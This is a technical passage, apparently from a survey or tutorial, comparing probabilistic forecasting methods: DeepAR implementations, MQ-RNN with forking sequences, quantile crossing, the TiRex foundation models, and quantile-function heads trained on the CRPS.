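Most current implementations default to the Student-t distribution. The exception among the four in the table is an older release of PyTorch Forecasting (*Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.deepar*). GluonTS still uses DeepAR as the worked example in its introduction, and AutoGluon builds its own version on GluonTS's code.

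| Implementation | Default head | Other choices | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SageMaker (AWS) | Student-t | Gaussian, beta, negative binomial, point forecast | Log-likelihood; absolute error for the point forecast |
| AutoGluon, built on GluonTS | Student-t | Other GluonTS output objects | Set by the output object |
| NeuralForecast (Nixtla) | Student-t | Normal, Poisson, negative binomial, Tweedie, Bernoulli, a spline quantile function | Distribution losses only |
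| PyTorch Forecasting 1.0.0 | Normal | Other distributions | Distribution losses only |

AWS recommends the negative binomial for counts, the beta for values between 0 and 1, and the Student-t for "bursty" real-valued data. The Tweedie family in NeuralForecast can assign a positive probability to exactly zero and spread the rest continuously over positive amounts, which suits rainfall or daily revenue.

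Mixtures are harder to find. NeuralForecast has Poisson, Gaussian and negative binomial mixture losses, but its DeepAR doesn't accept them. GluonTS had a mixture head in its older code, which used the MXNet framework. Current versions use PyTorch, and in April 2024 a user on the library's GitHub issues page was stuck trying to move the mixture head to PyTorch.

The libraries also differ in how strictly they tie DeepAR to a likelihood. In AutoGluon, the output object determines both the form of the forecast and the loss, so DeepAR's recurrent network can in principle work with a different kind of output head. NeuralForecast requires a distribution because the model has to sample a value at every step. It trains on the likelihood, but during validation it draws 100 sample paths by default and can score their quantiles with the pinball loss. Its latest version also accepts covariates known only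 for the past, which the original design did not allow.

### Staff planning at Amazon

Amazon's warehouse planners need to know what share of scheduled hours staff will actually work. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues describe a system that uses DeepAR to forecast this attendance rate for each shift up to eighteen weeks ahead. Its forecasts were 0.18% more accurate than those of a hybrid in which planners could override the model, so the main benefit is the time planners save. The error measures assess only the point forecasts, not the reliability of the intervals.

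Retraining every week reduced the error by 3.9% on average, but it also made the forecasts less stable. A network trained twice on the same data gives somewhat different forecasts because training starts from random weights, and planners cannot revise hiring decisions every time the forecasts change. The team therefore averaged the parameters of the several versions of the network with the lowest loss, instead of keeping only the best one. Over ten repeated runs, this narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts by 42.2%.

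The missing-value mechanism also helped with unusual events. Each week the system compares the new attendance figures with its previous forecast, and if they differ by more than a set threshold, it treats the new figures as missing. When one warehouse closed for a week, a run of zeros entered the data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the following forecast was off by an average of 0.19 without the filter and 0.04 with it.

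The same filter could stop the network from learning about a lasting change, since the first weeks of a new pattern also look like errors. The team accepts the data once an anomaly has lasted too long, so someone has to flag long closures by hand. Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues expected human experts to do better than the automated system during the COVID-19 pandemic, which began while they were writing.

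## The case for predicting a fixed set of quantiles directly

In the same year as DeepAR, another group at Amazon proposed MQ-RNN, a recurrent forecaster that outputs a few quantiles for every step of the horizon at once (Wen, Torkkola and colleagues, 2017, *A Multi-Horizon Quantile Recurrent Forecaster*). It needs neither a distribution family nor sample paths.

### From the hidden state to a grid of quantiles

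An LSTM encoder reads the known past, as in DeepAR, and arrives at the hidden state $h_t$ at the time $t$ of the forecast. The recurrent part ends there, and two feed-forward networks, which have no memory of their own, do the rest. The global network takes the hidden state and the covariates of all $H$ future steps. It outputs one vector for each future step and another that all the steps share:

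$$(c_{t+1},\dots,c_{t+H},\,c_a)=m_G(h_t,\,x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+H}).$$

The local network then runs once for each future step $k$ and outputs that step's quantiles at the chosen levels $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_J$:

$$(\hat q_{t,k}^{\,\alpha_1},\dots,\hat q_{t,k}^{\,\alpha_J})=m_L(c_{t+k},\,c_a,\,x_{t+k}).$$

A retailer who wants three levels for each of the next 52 weeks gets 156 numbers.

The local network uses the same weights at every step. If $x_{t+7}$ marks a promotion in week 7, the local network can raise the forecast for that week alone. The vector $c_{t+7}$ encodes that the week is seven steps away, which the local network needs to line up seasonal patterns. The global network takes all the future covariates as input because, as Wen and colleagues found, a coming holiday can change sales in the weeks before it. They also report that the shared vector $c_a$ made training more stable and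 the forecasts smoother.

The encoder never runs past time $t$, so its inputs can include quantities that nobody knows in advance, such as visits to a product's web page. The original DeepAR can't use these because it runs the same network through the horizon, where it would need their future values.

Training minimises the pinball loss, summed over forecast times, future steps and levels:

$$\sum_t\sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J}L_{\alpha_j}\left(y_{t+k},\,\hat q_{t,k}^{\,\alpha_j}\right).$$

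A modeller can give some terms more weight, for example the 0.9-quantiles of the next four weeks.

### Forking sequences

A training window like DeepAR's has one date at which the history stops and the forecast starts. Wen and colleagues instead use a scheme they named forking sequences, which attaches a copy of the decoder, with the same weights, to every time step of the series. The hidden state after week 30 produces forecasts for weeks 31 to 82, the state after week 31 produces forecasts for weeks 32 to 83, and so on. A single backpropagation pass uses the errors of all these forecasts. Near the end of the training data, some target weeks have no outcome yet, so the loss skips them. A forecast made three weeks before the end still trains the first three steps of the horizon.

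Forking reduces the encoder's work. Forecasting from every week of a 200-week series takes $1+2+\dots+200=20{,}100$ encoder updates if each forecast reprocesses the full history up to that week, but only 200 with forking. Without forking, limiting each history to 52 weeks still requires about 9,000 updates.

Potosnak, Wolff and colleagues (2025) showed in *Forking-Sequences* that training this way reduces the variance of the gradient in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of forecast dates per series, provided that gradients from dates far enough apart are independent. Larger batches of windows would reduce the variance just as well but would require more computation.

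They then trained MQ-RNN's design with five encoders, each in a forking version and a windows version, on 16 datasets from the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism forecasting competitions. The table gives the median change across datasets. Excess volatility measures how much the forecast for a given date changes from one forecast date to the next without becoming more accurate.

| Encoder | Change in scaled CRPS with forking | Change in excess volatility with forking |
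|---|---|---|
| RNN | −46.2% | +43.6% |
| LSTM | −49.3% | +75.1% |
| Convolutional | −28.6% | −35.1% |
| Transformer | −24.7% | +11.7% |
| State space (S4) | −6.4% | −2.8% |

The recurrent encoders gained the most accuracy from forking, but their scores without it were very poor. On the monthly M4 series, forking cut the LSTM's score from 0.304 to 0.110, which was still worse than exponential smoothing at 0.097. On the yearly M1 series, the LSTM scored above 0.99 with or without forking, against 0.11 for exponential smoothing, so it had learned almost nothing useful. These results are good evidence for forking as a training method, but they give little reason to choose an LSTM as the encoder.

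The recurrent networks also revised their forecasts more erratically when trained with forking. Averaging the forecasts made for the same week on successive dates reduced this volatility by about 13%, but the LSTM's volatility was still 52% higher than that of its window-trained version.

### Amazon demand and an electricity competition

Wen and colleagues tested MQ-RNN on the weekly demand for about 60,000 Amazon products. They trained on data from before 2016 and forecast up to 52 weeks ahead from each week of 2016, at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. To find out which part of the design mattered, they compared it with three variants and kept the other settings as similar as they could:

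- One variant kept the network and the forking but replaced the quantiles with a log-normal likelihood, in which $\log(y+1)$ follows a normal distribution.
- Another kept the quantiles but trained on one randomly chosen forecast date per series at a time.
- The last used the log-normal likelihood and random forecast dates, and fed its own predicted mean back in at each step.

MQ-RNN had the lowest loss of the four models at every horizon. The log-normal variant's 80% intervals were on average almost twice as wide as MQ-RNN's. Both quantile-based networks did especially well at the 0.9 quantile. Wen and colleagues suspect that the log-normal has the wrong tails for this data. Without forking, the training loss was more erratic and stopped improving early.

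They had expected the feedback variant to get worse at long horizons, and it did not, although its forecasts were usually flat. They intended it as a stand-in for DeepAR, but it feeds back only its mean, whereas DeepAR feeds back samples, so its later forecasts leave out the uncertainty of the earlier steps. The experiment therefore shows that quantiles beat one particular likelihood on the same network, but not how MQ-RNN compares with DeepAR's negative binomial head and sample paths.

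Wen and colleagues also tried other encoders. Giving the LSTM the last 52 demand values as extra inputs worked better than connecting it to its last 52 hidden states. The most accurate version, MQ-CNN, has no recurrence and instead encodes the series with a stack of dilated convolutions, in which each layer combines values that lie further apart than in the layer below. If the gap doubles each time, nine layers that each combine two values can cover 512 steps, so last year's demand reaches the output after a few operations instead of 52 updates of a hidden state. They caution that this version had its own settings, which may explain part of its lead. MQ-CNN was later used more widely at Amazon, where Hoffmann (2023) combined it with DeepAR and four other methods in *Impact of HPO on AutoML Forecasting Ensembles*.

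The second test used two problems from the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition. Entrants had to forecast 99 quantiles of hourly electricity prices for the next day and of hourly load for the next month, 12 times each. Wen and colleagues trained MQ-RNN to predict only the 0.01, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99 quantiles and linearly interpolated the other 94.

| Average quantile loss | Price | Load |
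|---|---|---|
| MQ-RNN | 2.63 | 7.43 |
| Competition winner | 2.72 | 7.45 |
| Second place | 2.73 | 7.51 |
| Third place | 2.82 | 7.83 |

MQ-RNN beat the winner by 3.3% on price and 0.3% on load. It needed little tuning, but its designers worked three years later, when the outcomes were already public, so the load result is best read as a tie.

### What the design avoids

A quantile head requires no choice of distribution family. The same network can output skewed quantiles for spare parts and nearly symmetric ones for electricity load. Outliers also distort its intervals less. In the earlier example, where rare large values made the normal distribution's 90% interval far too wide, minimizing the pinball loss at levels 0.05 and 0.95 would give the correct interval with enough data.

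Predicting quantiles directly also avoids sampling. With 200 sample paths over 52 weeks, DeepAR performs 10,400 network updates per item after it has read the history, and its quantiles still contain random error. If the forecast distribution is standard normal, the 0.9-quantile estimated from 200 draws has a standard error of about 0.12. MQ-RNN runs its global network once and its local network 52 times, and repeated runs give identical quantiles.

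The third reason, on which advocates put the most weight, is that the network never receives its own output as input. When an autoregressive network does, small errors can compound. Suppose a series keeps 90% of its deviation from the mean at each step and the model has learned 95%. Ten steps ahead, 35% of the deviation remains, but the iterated model predicts 60%. A network trained directly on outcomes ten steps ahead can learn the 35% from the data. Wen and colleagues cite a 2007 survey by Chevillon, which found direct forecasts less biased and more robust when the model is wrong.

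If the one-step model is right, however, iterating it usually makes better use of limited data than learning each horizon separately. Wen and colleagues' feedback variant had no disadvantage at long horizons, which suggests that compounding errors are not always a serious problem in practice. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (Kan, Park and colleagues, 2022) contrasts the accumulation of errors in iterated models with a drawback of direct models, which typically do not describe how the future steps depend on one another.

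### The newsvendor's stock

The fourth reason concerns decisions. A newsvendor must choose how many papers to stock before knowing the day's demand. Suppose each missed sale costs 4 (the underage cost) and each unsold paper costs 1 (the overage cost). With stock $q$ and demand $y$, the day's cost is

$$4\,(y-q)_+ +1\,(q-y)_+=5\left[0.8\,(y-q)_+ +0.2\,(q-y)_+\right]=5\,L_{0.8}(y,q).$$

The cost is five times the pinball loss at level 0.8, so stocking the 0.8-quantile of demand minimizes the expected cost. For any underage cost $c_u$ and overage cost $c_o$, the best quantile level is $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$.

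If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the 0.8-quantile is about 117 papers, and stocking that many has an expected cost of 28.0 a day. Stocking the mean of 100 would have an expected cost of 39.9.

A network trained at level 0.8 therefore minimises the newsvendor's cost. Training with a likelihood can improve the fit in parts of the distribution that don't affect the order, while making the quantile that determines it less accurate. The quantile loss matches the cost exactly only when the decision covers a single period. A shop that orders once for the next three weeks needs a quantile of total demand, which it cannot get by adding up three weekly quantiles.

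### Fixed levels and missing tails

The modeller has to choose the quantile levels before training. If the newsvendor's cost per unit of unmet demand rises from 4 to 9 while the cost per unsold unit stays at 1, the best level rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and a network trained only at 0.8 does not predict that quantile.

Interpolation helps between levels that are close together. With exact quantiles at 0.5 and 0.9, a straight line puts the newsvendor's 0.8-quantile at 119 papers instead of 117, and the expected cost rises only from 28.0 to 28.2. The error grows towards the tails. For a standard normal distribution, a line between the exact quantiles at 0.01 and 0.25, two of the levels in the electricity test, puts the 0.05-quantile at −2.05 instead of −1.64.

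Interpolation can't extend past the outermost predicted quantile, so a head that stops at 0.9 gives no information about how bad the worst tenth of outcomes could be. *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* (2026), a study of rainfall maps, gives the example of two places with the same median of 10 mm but 0.999-quantiles of 20 and 220 mm, which face very different risks of flooding. A modeller can add an output at 0.999, but only one training outcome in a thousand will lie above it, so the network has little data to learn it from.

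### Quantile crossing

Minimizing the sum of pinball losses does not prevent quantiles from crossing, which happens when a higher quantile level gets a lower value. If a network outputs 12 as the median and 10 as the 0.9-quantile, an outcome of at most 10 has probability 0.9 and an outcome of at most 12 has probability 0.5, so the range between them has probability −0.4. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that, in bad cases where a separate model fits each level, over 80% of observations have at least one crossing. The outputs of MQ-RNN share a hidden state and most of their weights, which makes crossing less likely but does not rule it out.

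The usual repair is to sort the outputs after the forecast. This can only help the score. Take two levels $\alpha<\beta$ with crossed forecasts $a>b$. Since $L_\alpha(y,q)=\alpha(y-q)+(q-y)_+$, swapping the two forecasts changes only the first term, and the total loss falls by

$$(\beta-\alpha)(a-b),$$

whatever the outcome. In the example it falls by $0.4\times2=0.8$. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* objects that sorted quantiles no longer minimise the loss the model was trained on. Sorting does improve on the raw outputs, but a model that had respected the order during training might have found better ones. Crossing is also a symptom of poor estimates, and two bad quantiles remain bad in the right order.

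Sorting the outputs inside the training loop causes a different problem. *Multi-Quantile Regression for Extreme Precipitation Downscaling* explains that an output may land in the top position for one example and in the middle for the next, so it is trained on different quantile levels and cannot specialise in any of them.

A network can avoid crossing altogether if it outputs the lowest quantile and a series of non-negative increments. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the form

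$$\hat q^{\,\alpha_1}=b,\qquad \hat q^{\,\alpha_j}=b+\sum_{m=2}^{j}\log\left(1+e^{\Delta_m}\right),$$

where the network outputs $b$ and the unrestricted numbers $\Delta_m$, and the softplus function makes each increment positive. The order then holds for every input, and each output keeps its own level throughout training. But an error in $b$ now shifts every quantile, and two quantiles can never be exactly equal. For an item that sells nothing in most weeks, the 0.1- and 0.5-quantiles should both be zero, and the head can only come close.

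Increments also leave the levels fixed and the tails missing. Incremental spline quantile functions extend the idea to a continuous curve.

### TiRex: a pretrained recurrent model

MQ-RNN learns from one company's series and forecasts series of the same kind. Since then, many researchers have turned to foundation models, which are trained once on a very large and varied collection of series and can forecast new ones without further training. Most are transformers, but *TiRex* (Auer, Podest and colleagues, 2025) presents a recurrent one that outputs quantiles directly. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives its size as 35 million parameters, which is small for a foundation model.

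TiRex replaces the LSTM cell with the sLSTM, which Maximilian Beck and colleagues introduced in 2024. In an ordinary LSTM the input gate $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The sLSTM uses an exponential and keeps a running total $n_t$ of the weights:

$$g_t=\exp(W_gu_t+b_g),\qquad c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+g_t\odot\tanh(W_cu_t+b_c),$$

$$n_t=f_t\odot n_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\frac{c_t}{n_t}.$$

The ratio $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of everything the cell has taken in, and the exponential lets a new input outweigh all the earlier ones. If the old total is 10, the forget gate is 1 and the exponent is 5, the new input has weight 148 and makes up 94% of the average. The cell can therefore revise its memory quickly when a series changes.

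The network cuts the series into patches of 32 consecutive values and turns each patch into one input vector, so a history of 2,048 values takes 64 updates. At each patch, it outputs nine quantiles for every value in the next patch.

For longer horizons, TiRex treats the future as missing data. It extends the input past the last observation with placeholder patches that contain no values. At each patch, the network updates its hidden state and outputs quantiles for another 32 steps. The network therefore remains recurrent over the horizon, unlike MQ-RNN, but it never uses its own forecasts as inputs.

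To prepare the network for this, training hides runs of patches inside the known history. *HART* (2026) adopts the method and describes its steps. For each training series, the procedure draws a run length and a masking probability at random, divides the series into groups of that length, and hides each group with that probability. The loss still includes the hidden values. *Toto 2.0* (2026) reports that TiRex uses run lengths of up to 5 patches and probabilities of up to 0.25. A run of five hidden patches trains the network to forecast up to six patches, or 192 steps, ahead, and neighbouring hidden groups can form longer runs.

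Training applies the pinball loss at every output patch, so a single pass over one series trains forecasts from many dates, as with forking sequences. The masking weakens this advantage somewhat because, as *Timestral* (2026) points out, a patch hidden to create a long-range forecast is also missing from the history of all later forecasts in that series.

### TiRex-2: more levels and covariates

In July 2026 the same group released a successor. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, raised the number of quantile levels in training from nine to 99, from 0.01 to 0.99. The loss averages over all of them:

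$$\frac1{99\,N}\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{99}L_{j/100}\left(y_t,\hat q_t^{\,j/100}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of observed target values and the sum over $t$ runs through them, leaving out missing ones. The training also limits the influence of individual series with a very high loss.

Before a series enters the network, TiRex-2 subtracts its mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is almost linear near zero and logarithmic further out. A value 100 standard deviations above the mean becomes 5.3. The model reverses these steps at the output. The reverse transformation is an increasing function, so it maps the 0.9-quantile on the transformed scale to the 0.9-quantile on the original scale, but it generally would not map the mean to the mean because it is nonlinear.

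The recurrent part now alternates sLSTM blocks with mLSTM blocks, which store their memory in a matrix and allow more parallel computation. This made training 25% faster and barely changed accuracy. The first phase of training took about 50 hours on two H100 processors, with histories of 2,048 steps and horizons of 320. It used roughly 30 million series from a public collection, 15 million synthetic series and 2.5 million from a benchmark's training set. A shorter second phase extended the history to 8,192 steps and the horizon to 512.

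TiRex-2 also accepts covariates, which the first TiRex did not. Like MQ-RNN's global network, it lets a future holiday influence forecasts for the weeks before it. It does this by running its recurrent network both forwards and backwards over covariates with known future values, but only forwards over the target series. Attention layers pass information from the covariates to the target but not the reverse, because covariates containing target information could carry later target values back to an earlier forecast. Without this restriction, accuracy on a benchmark with many covariates was clearly lower.

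Because the target's hidden state depends only on the past, the model can add new data without reprocessing the old. In streaming tests, each new patch took about 15.5 milliseconds regardless of the history's length, while recomputing the forecast from a history of about a million steps took 2.07 seconds. NXAI's open-source package, *TiRex-2*, does not include streaming, which is available in a commercial version.

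The choice of levels matters more in a pretrained model, since most users will not retrain it for their own costs. The 99 levels include the newsvendor's 0.8 and the level that almost anyone with moderate costs would need. But the package returns only nine quantiles per step, and even the full set stops at 0.99. The quantiles can also still cross. Podest and colleagues describe no constraint on the order of the outputs, and with levels as close as 0.50 and 0.51, a very small error can swap two of them. Sorting would repair such swaps with very little computation.

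Transformer models have since adopted parts of the design. *Toto 2.0* adopted TiRex's masking and replaced its predecessor's mixture of Student-t distributions with nine quantiles. The masking suits a transformer even better, because a transformer can process all the placeholder patches in one call, while a recurrent network needs one update for each. *$t_0$* (2026) combines the masking with five quantile levels and softplus increments.

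For horizons beyond 1,024 steps, *$t_0$* forecasts in blocks and feeds each block's forecast back as history for the next, with a separate path for each of its five quantile levels. The path for level 0.9 therefore continues from a history in which every forecast value equalled its own 0.9-quantile, which is far less likely than one in ten. In 2017, Wen and colleagues had already called feeding quantiles back into a network hard to justify.

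## The case for learning the whole quantile function with the CRPS

TiRex-2 averages the pinball loss over 99 quantile levels. As the number of levels grows, such an average approaches the integral of the loss over all levels between 0 and 1, which is half the CRPS. A network that minimises the full integral has to describe a whole quantile function $Q$, so it can sample from its forecast, which MQ-RNN could not do. If $\alpha$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then $Q(\alpha)$ is a draw from the forecast distribution, because it falls below any value $x$ with probability $F(x)$. The network can feed that draw into its next step to produce sample paths as DeepAR does, but without assuming a distribution family.

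A network can represent a quantile function as a piecewise linear function, as a sum of increments with added tails, or implicitly, by taking the quantile level as an input and returning the quantile.

### A chain of straight lines

Gasthaus and colleagues proposed the first of these designs, SQF-RNN, in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs*. It keeps an autoregressive LSTM much like DeepAR's and changes the output head. The quantile function is a linear spline, made of $L$ straight pieces that join at points called knots:

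$$Q(\alpha)=\gamma+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(\beta_l-\beta_{l-1})(\alpha-d_l)_+,\qquad \beta_0=0.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the value at level 0, $d_l$ is the level at which piece $l$ begins, and $\beta_l$ is the slope of that piece. Each term of the sum is zero up to its knot $d_l$, where it changes the slope from $\beta_{l-1}$ to $\beta_l$.

The hidden state determines all of these numbers at every time step. The intercept $\gamma$ can take any value. The head applies the softmax function to $L$ unrestricted outputs to get the widths of the pieces, which are positive and add up to 1. The first knot is $d_1=0$, and each later knot is the sum of the widths before it. The softplus function makes each slope $\beta_l$ positive, so the quantile function always increases and the quantiles cannot cross, whatever the hidden state.

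With two pieces and equal softmax inputs, each piece covers half the quantile levels. Softplus inputs of 0.54 and 2.95 give slopes of about 1 and 3. With $\gamma=0$, the quantile function rises from 0 at level 0 to 0.5 at the median and 2 at level 1. A uniform draw of 0.9 gives a sample of $0.5+3\times0.4=1.7$.

The density is one over the slope of the quantile function, so it is 1 for values between 0 and 0.5 and 1/3 for values between 0.5 and 2. It is low where the function is steep and high where it is nearly flat. With enough pieces, the head can represent the load of a machine that is either idle or at full load by joining two nearly flat pieces with a steep one.

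The positivity constraint applies to the slopes, not to the changes in slope. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* that a head with only positive changes could represent only convex quantile functions. The density of such a forecast could only fall from left to right, so it could not be shaped like a normal distribution.

### The CRPS in closed form

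The integral in the CRPS would be a nuisance if the network had to approximate it at every training step. For a linear spline it has an exact formula. Rewrite the pinball loss as $L_\alpha(y,q)=\alpha(y-q)+(q-y)_+$ and let $\tilde\alpha$ be the level at which the quantile function reaches the outcome, $Q(\tilde\alpha)=y$. The second term counts only above that level, so

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=2\int_0^1\alpha\,(y-Q(\alpha))\,d\alpha+2\int_{\tilde\alpha}^1(Q(\alpha)-y)\,d\alpha.$$

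Now substitute the spline. The outcome and the intercept together contribute $(2\tilde\alpha-1)(y-\gamma)$. A term $(\alpha-d_l)_+$ contributes

$$-2\int_{d_l}^1\alpha(\alpha-d_l)\,d\alpha+2\int_{\max(\tilde\alpha,d_l)}^1(\alpha-d_l)\,d\alpha=\frac{(1-d_l)^3}3-(\tilde\alpha-d_l)_+^2,$$

and the sum is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=(2\tilde\alpha-1)(y-\gamma)+\sum_{l=1}^L(\beta_l-\beta_{l-1})\left[\frac{(1-d_l)^3}3-(\tilde\alpha-d_l)_+^2\right].$$

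Suppose the outcome is 1.25 in the example with slopes 1 and 3. It lies on the second piece, where $0.5+3(\tilde\alpha-0.5)=1.25$ gives $\tilde\alpha=0.75$. The slope changes are 1 at level 0 and 2 at level 0.5, so

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=0.5\times1.25+\left[\tfrac13-0.5625\right]+2\left[\tfrac{0.125}3-0.0625\right]=0.625-0.229-0.042=0.354.$$

The original definition of the CRPS gives the same number. The stretch from 0 to 0.5 contributes 0.042, the stretch from 0.5 to the outcome contributes 0.297, and the stretch above the outcome contributes 0.016.

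To find $\tilde\alpha$, the program evaluates the spline at its knots, picks the piece that contains the outcome and solves one linear equation. With 50 pieces, a binary search needs about six comparisons. During training, the program can treat $\tilde\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, because the derivative of the formula with respect to $\tilde\alpha$ is $2(y-Q(\tilde\alpha))$, which is zero when $Q(\tilde\alpha)=y$.

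If the outcome lies beyond either end of the spline, $\tilde\alpha$ is 0 or 1 and the formula still holds. In the example, an outcome of 3 scores 1.92 and an outcome of 4 scores 2.92. The forecast density at both values is zero, so the log score would be infinite and maximum likelihood would have no usable gradient. The CRPS still has a gradient there, and training on it moves the upper end of the spline towards the outcome.

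The CRPS is in the units of the data, so a series ten times as large produces ten times the loss and dominates the gradients, which doesn't happen with a normal likelihood. Van Belle and colleagues divide each CRPS by the average change from one step to the next in that series' recent history, so that every training window counts about equally. Without this scaling, CRPS training gives the most weight to the largest series, as DeepAR does deliberately by sampling their windows more often.

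### Increments with tails

A linear spline stops at a finite value at each end. In *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting*, Park, Maddix and colleagues (2021) instead start from a few fixed quantile levels and attach infinite tails. They call the result an incremental quantile function (IQF).

The head first outputs quantiles at $K$ chosen levels. It starts from the lowest and adds non-negative increments so that the quantiles cannot cross, as some fixed-quantile heads do. Park and colleagues allow the increments to pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, where other designs use a softplus. With a ReLU, two neighbouring quantiles can be exactly equal, but an output of zero passes back no gradient, so an increment that reaches zero may be slow to become positive again.

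Between neighbouring levels, the function is a straight line. Above the highest level $\alpha_K$ it follows an exponential distribution:

$$Q(\alpha)=\hat q^{\,\alpha_{K}}+s\,\log\frac{1-\alpha_{K}}{1-\alpha},\qquad s=\frac{\hat q^{\,\alpha_K}-\hat q^{\,\alpha_{K-1}}}{\log\frac{1-\alpha_{K-1}}{1-\alpha_K}}.$$

The network doesn't need to output the scale $s$ separately, because the curve has to pass through the two outermost quantiles. If the top two levels are 0.9 and 0.99, each tenfold drop in the chance of exceeding a quantile raises that quantile by the same amount. For example, if the 0.9-quantile of demand is 100 units and the 0.99-quantile is 140, the 0.999-quantile is 180. The lower tail works the same way in the opposite direction.

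The exponential tail is an assumption about the tail's shape, and it can make extreme quantiles too high or too low. Given the exact 0.9- and 0.99-quantiles of a standard normal distribution, it puts the 0.999-quantile at 3.37, above the true value of 3.09. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, it gives 7.44, well below the true value of 10.21. A planner who set stock at the 0.999-quantile would hold slightly too much in the first case and far too little in the second.

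Incremental *spline* quantile functions (ISQF) relax both parts. Between two fixed levels, the head can add further knots, whose positions and heights it learns, while the curve still passes through the quantiles at the fixed levels. The tails need only start at the outermost quantile, and the network learns how fast they fall. They can also follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, which for the upper tail gives

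$$Q(\alpha)=\hat q^{\,\alpha_K}+\frac\mu\eta\left[\left(\frac{1-\alpha_K}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\eta}-1\right]$$

with a learned scale $\mu$ and shape $\eta$. (The paper's own formula for this tail contains a slip: it gives level 0 at the outermost quantile, where it should give $\alpha_K$.) As $\eta$ approaches zero, the tail becomes exponential. A shape of 1/3 matches the power law of the Student-t with three degrees of freedom. The shape must stay below 1, since the mean and the CRPS are otherwise infinite.

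Park and colleagues derive the exact CRPS by splitting the integral into the lower tail, the middle and the upper tail. The middle works like the spline above. For the exponential upper tail, write $p=1-\alpha_K$ for its probability. When the outcome lies below the tail, the tail contributes

$$2\int_{\alpha_K}^1(1-\alpha)(Q(\alpha)-y)\,d\alpha=p^2\left(\hat q^{\,\alpha_K}-y+\tfrac s2\right).$$

With $\alpha_K=0.99$, a roughly standard normal forecast and an outcome of 0, the quantile levels above $\alpha_K$ contribute 0.0003 to a total CRPS of 0.23. The network therefore learns almost nothing about the tail from ordinary outcomes and has to rely on the one outcome in a hundred that exceeds the $\alpha_K$ quantile.

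Park and colleagues tested these heads on MQ-CNN, a convolutional rather than recurrent network. But the heads need only a final hidden vector, so they fit an autoregressive recurrent network equally well. At each step, the network then draws a new quantile level uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses the quantile at that level as input to the next step.

### A bound on the excess loss

The same paper gives a theoretical guarantee. Let $m$ be the number of series and $H$ the horizon, and suppose that no target exceeds $D$ in absolute value. Compare the fitted network with the best network of the same design. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted network's expected CRPS over the forecast period is higher by at most

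$$2\Delta+2\,\mathfrak R_{mH}(\mathcal Q)+\frac{4D}{\sqrt{mH}}\sqrt{\log\frac1\delta}.$$

The discrepancy $\Delta$ is the largest rise in expected loss, over all settings of the network's weights, between the last $H$ steps of the training data and the $H$ steps to be forecast. Its expected version is zero if the series are stationary or periodic. More data cannot reduce it, because past sales cannot show the effects of a change that has not yet occurred.

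The second term is the Rademacher complexity of the class $\mathcal Q$ of quantile functions the network can produce. It measures how closely functions in the class can match random signs, so it is larger for more flexible classes and usually shrinks as the sample grows. The third term accounts for the possibility that the sample is unrepresentative by chance. For 10,000 series, a horizon of 24 steps and $\delta=0.05$, it is 1.4% of $D$.

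The third term can still be large, because $D$ bounds the largest value in the whole collection. In a catalogue where one item sells 10,000 units a week and most sell five, this term alone is 141 units, so the bound is useless for a typical item. The proof also applies McDiarmid's inequality, which requires independent outcomes, to all $mH$ values, although sales of the same item in neighbouring weeks are rarely independent. The bound holds for any class of quantile functions, so it gives no reason to prefer increments to another head. It does identify change over time, flexibility and sample size as the sources of error.

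### The level as an input

Gouttes and colleagues at Zalando proposed IQN-RNN, whose head takes a level $\alpha$ as an input and returns the quantile at that level, so it needs no fixed levels or knots. Dabney and colleagues had developed this technique in 2018 for reinforcement learning.

The recurrent part produces a hidden state $h_t$ as in DeepAR, and the head turns the level into a vector of the same length:

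$$\phi(\alpha)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{63}\cos(\pi i\alpha)\,w_i+b\right),$$

where the vectors $w_i$ and $b$ are learned weights. It then multiplies this vector into the state and passes the product through a two-layer network $g$:

$$\hat q_t(\alpha)=g\left(h_t\odot(1+\phi(\alpha))\right).$$

The cosines make it easier for the network to treat nearby levels differently. The raw numbers 0.98 and 0.99 are almost the same input, but the fastest cosine goes through more than thirty cycles between 0 and 1, so its values at the two levels differ clearly. Since $\phi$ is never negative, the factor $1+\phi(\alpha)$ leaves an entry of the hidden state unchanged or amplifies it. The multiplication makes the effect of the level depend on the state, because an entry of $h_t$ that is close to zero changes little with the level. If an entry represents an upcoming promotion, for example, the network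 can use it to raise the upper quantiles in promotion weeks without affecting them much in other weeks.

Training draws a new uniform level for every observation at every time step and applies the pinball loss at that level. Averaged over the random level, the loss is

$$\mathbb E_\alpha\,L_\alpha\left(y,\hat q(\alpha)\right)=\int_0^1L_\alpha\left(y,\hat q(\alpha)\right)d\alpha=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CRPS},$$

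so each draw is an unbiased estimate of half the CRPS, and the network needs no closed form.

The last equality assumes that $\hat q$ increases with the level, which IQN-RNN does not guarantee. Gouttes and colleagues avoid the problem by forecasting from samples instead of the raw quantiles. They generate 100 sample paths by drawing a random level at each step and feeding the resulting value back into the network. They then compute every quantile from the sampled values, so the quantiles are in order.

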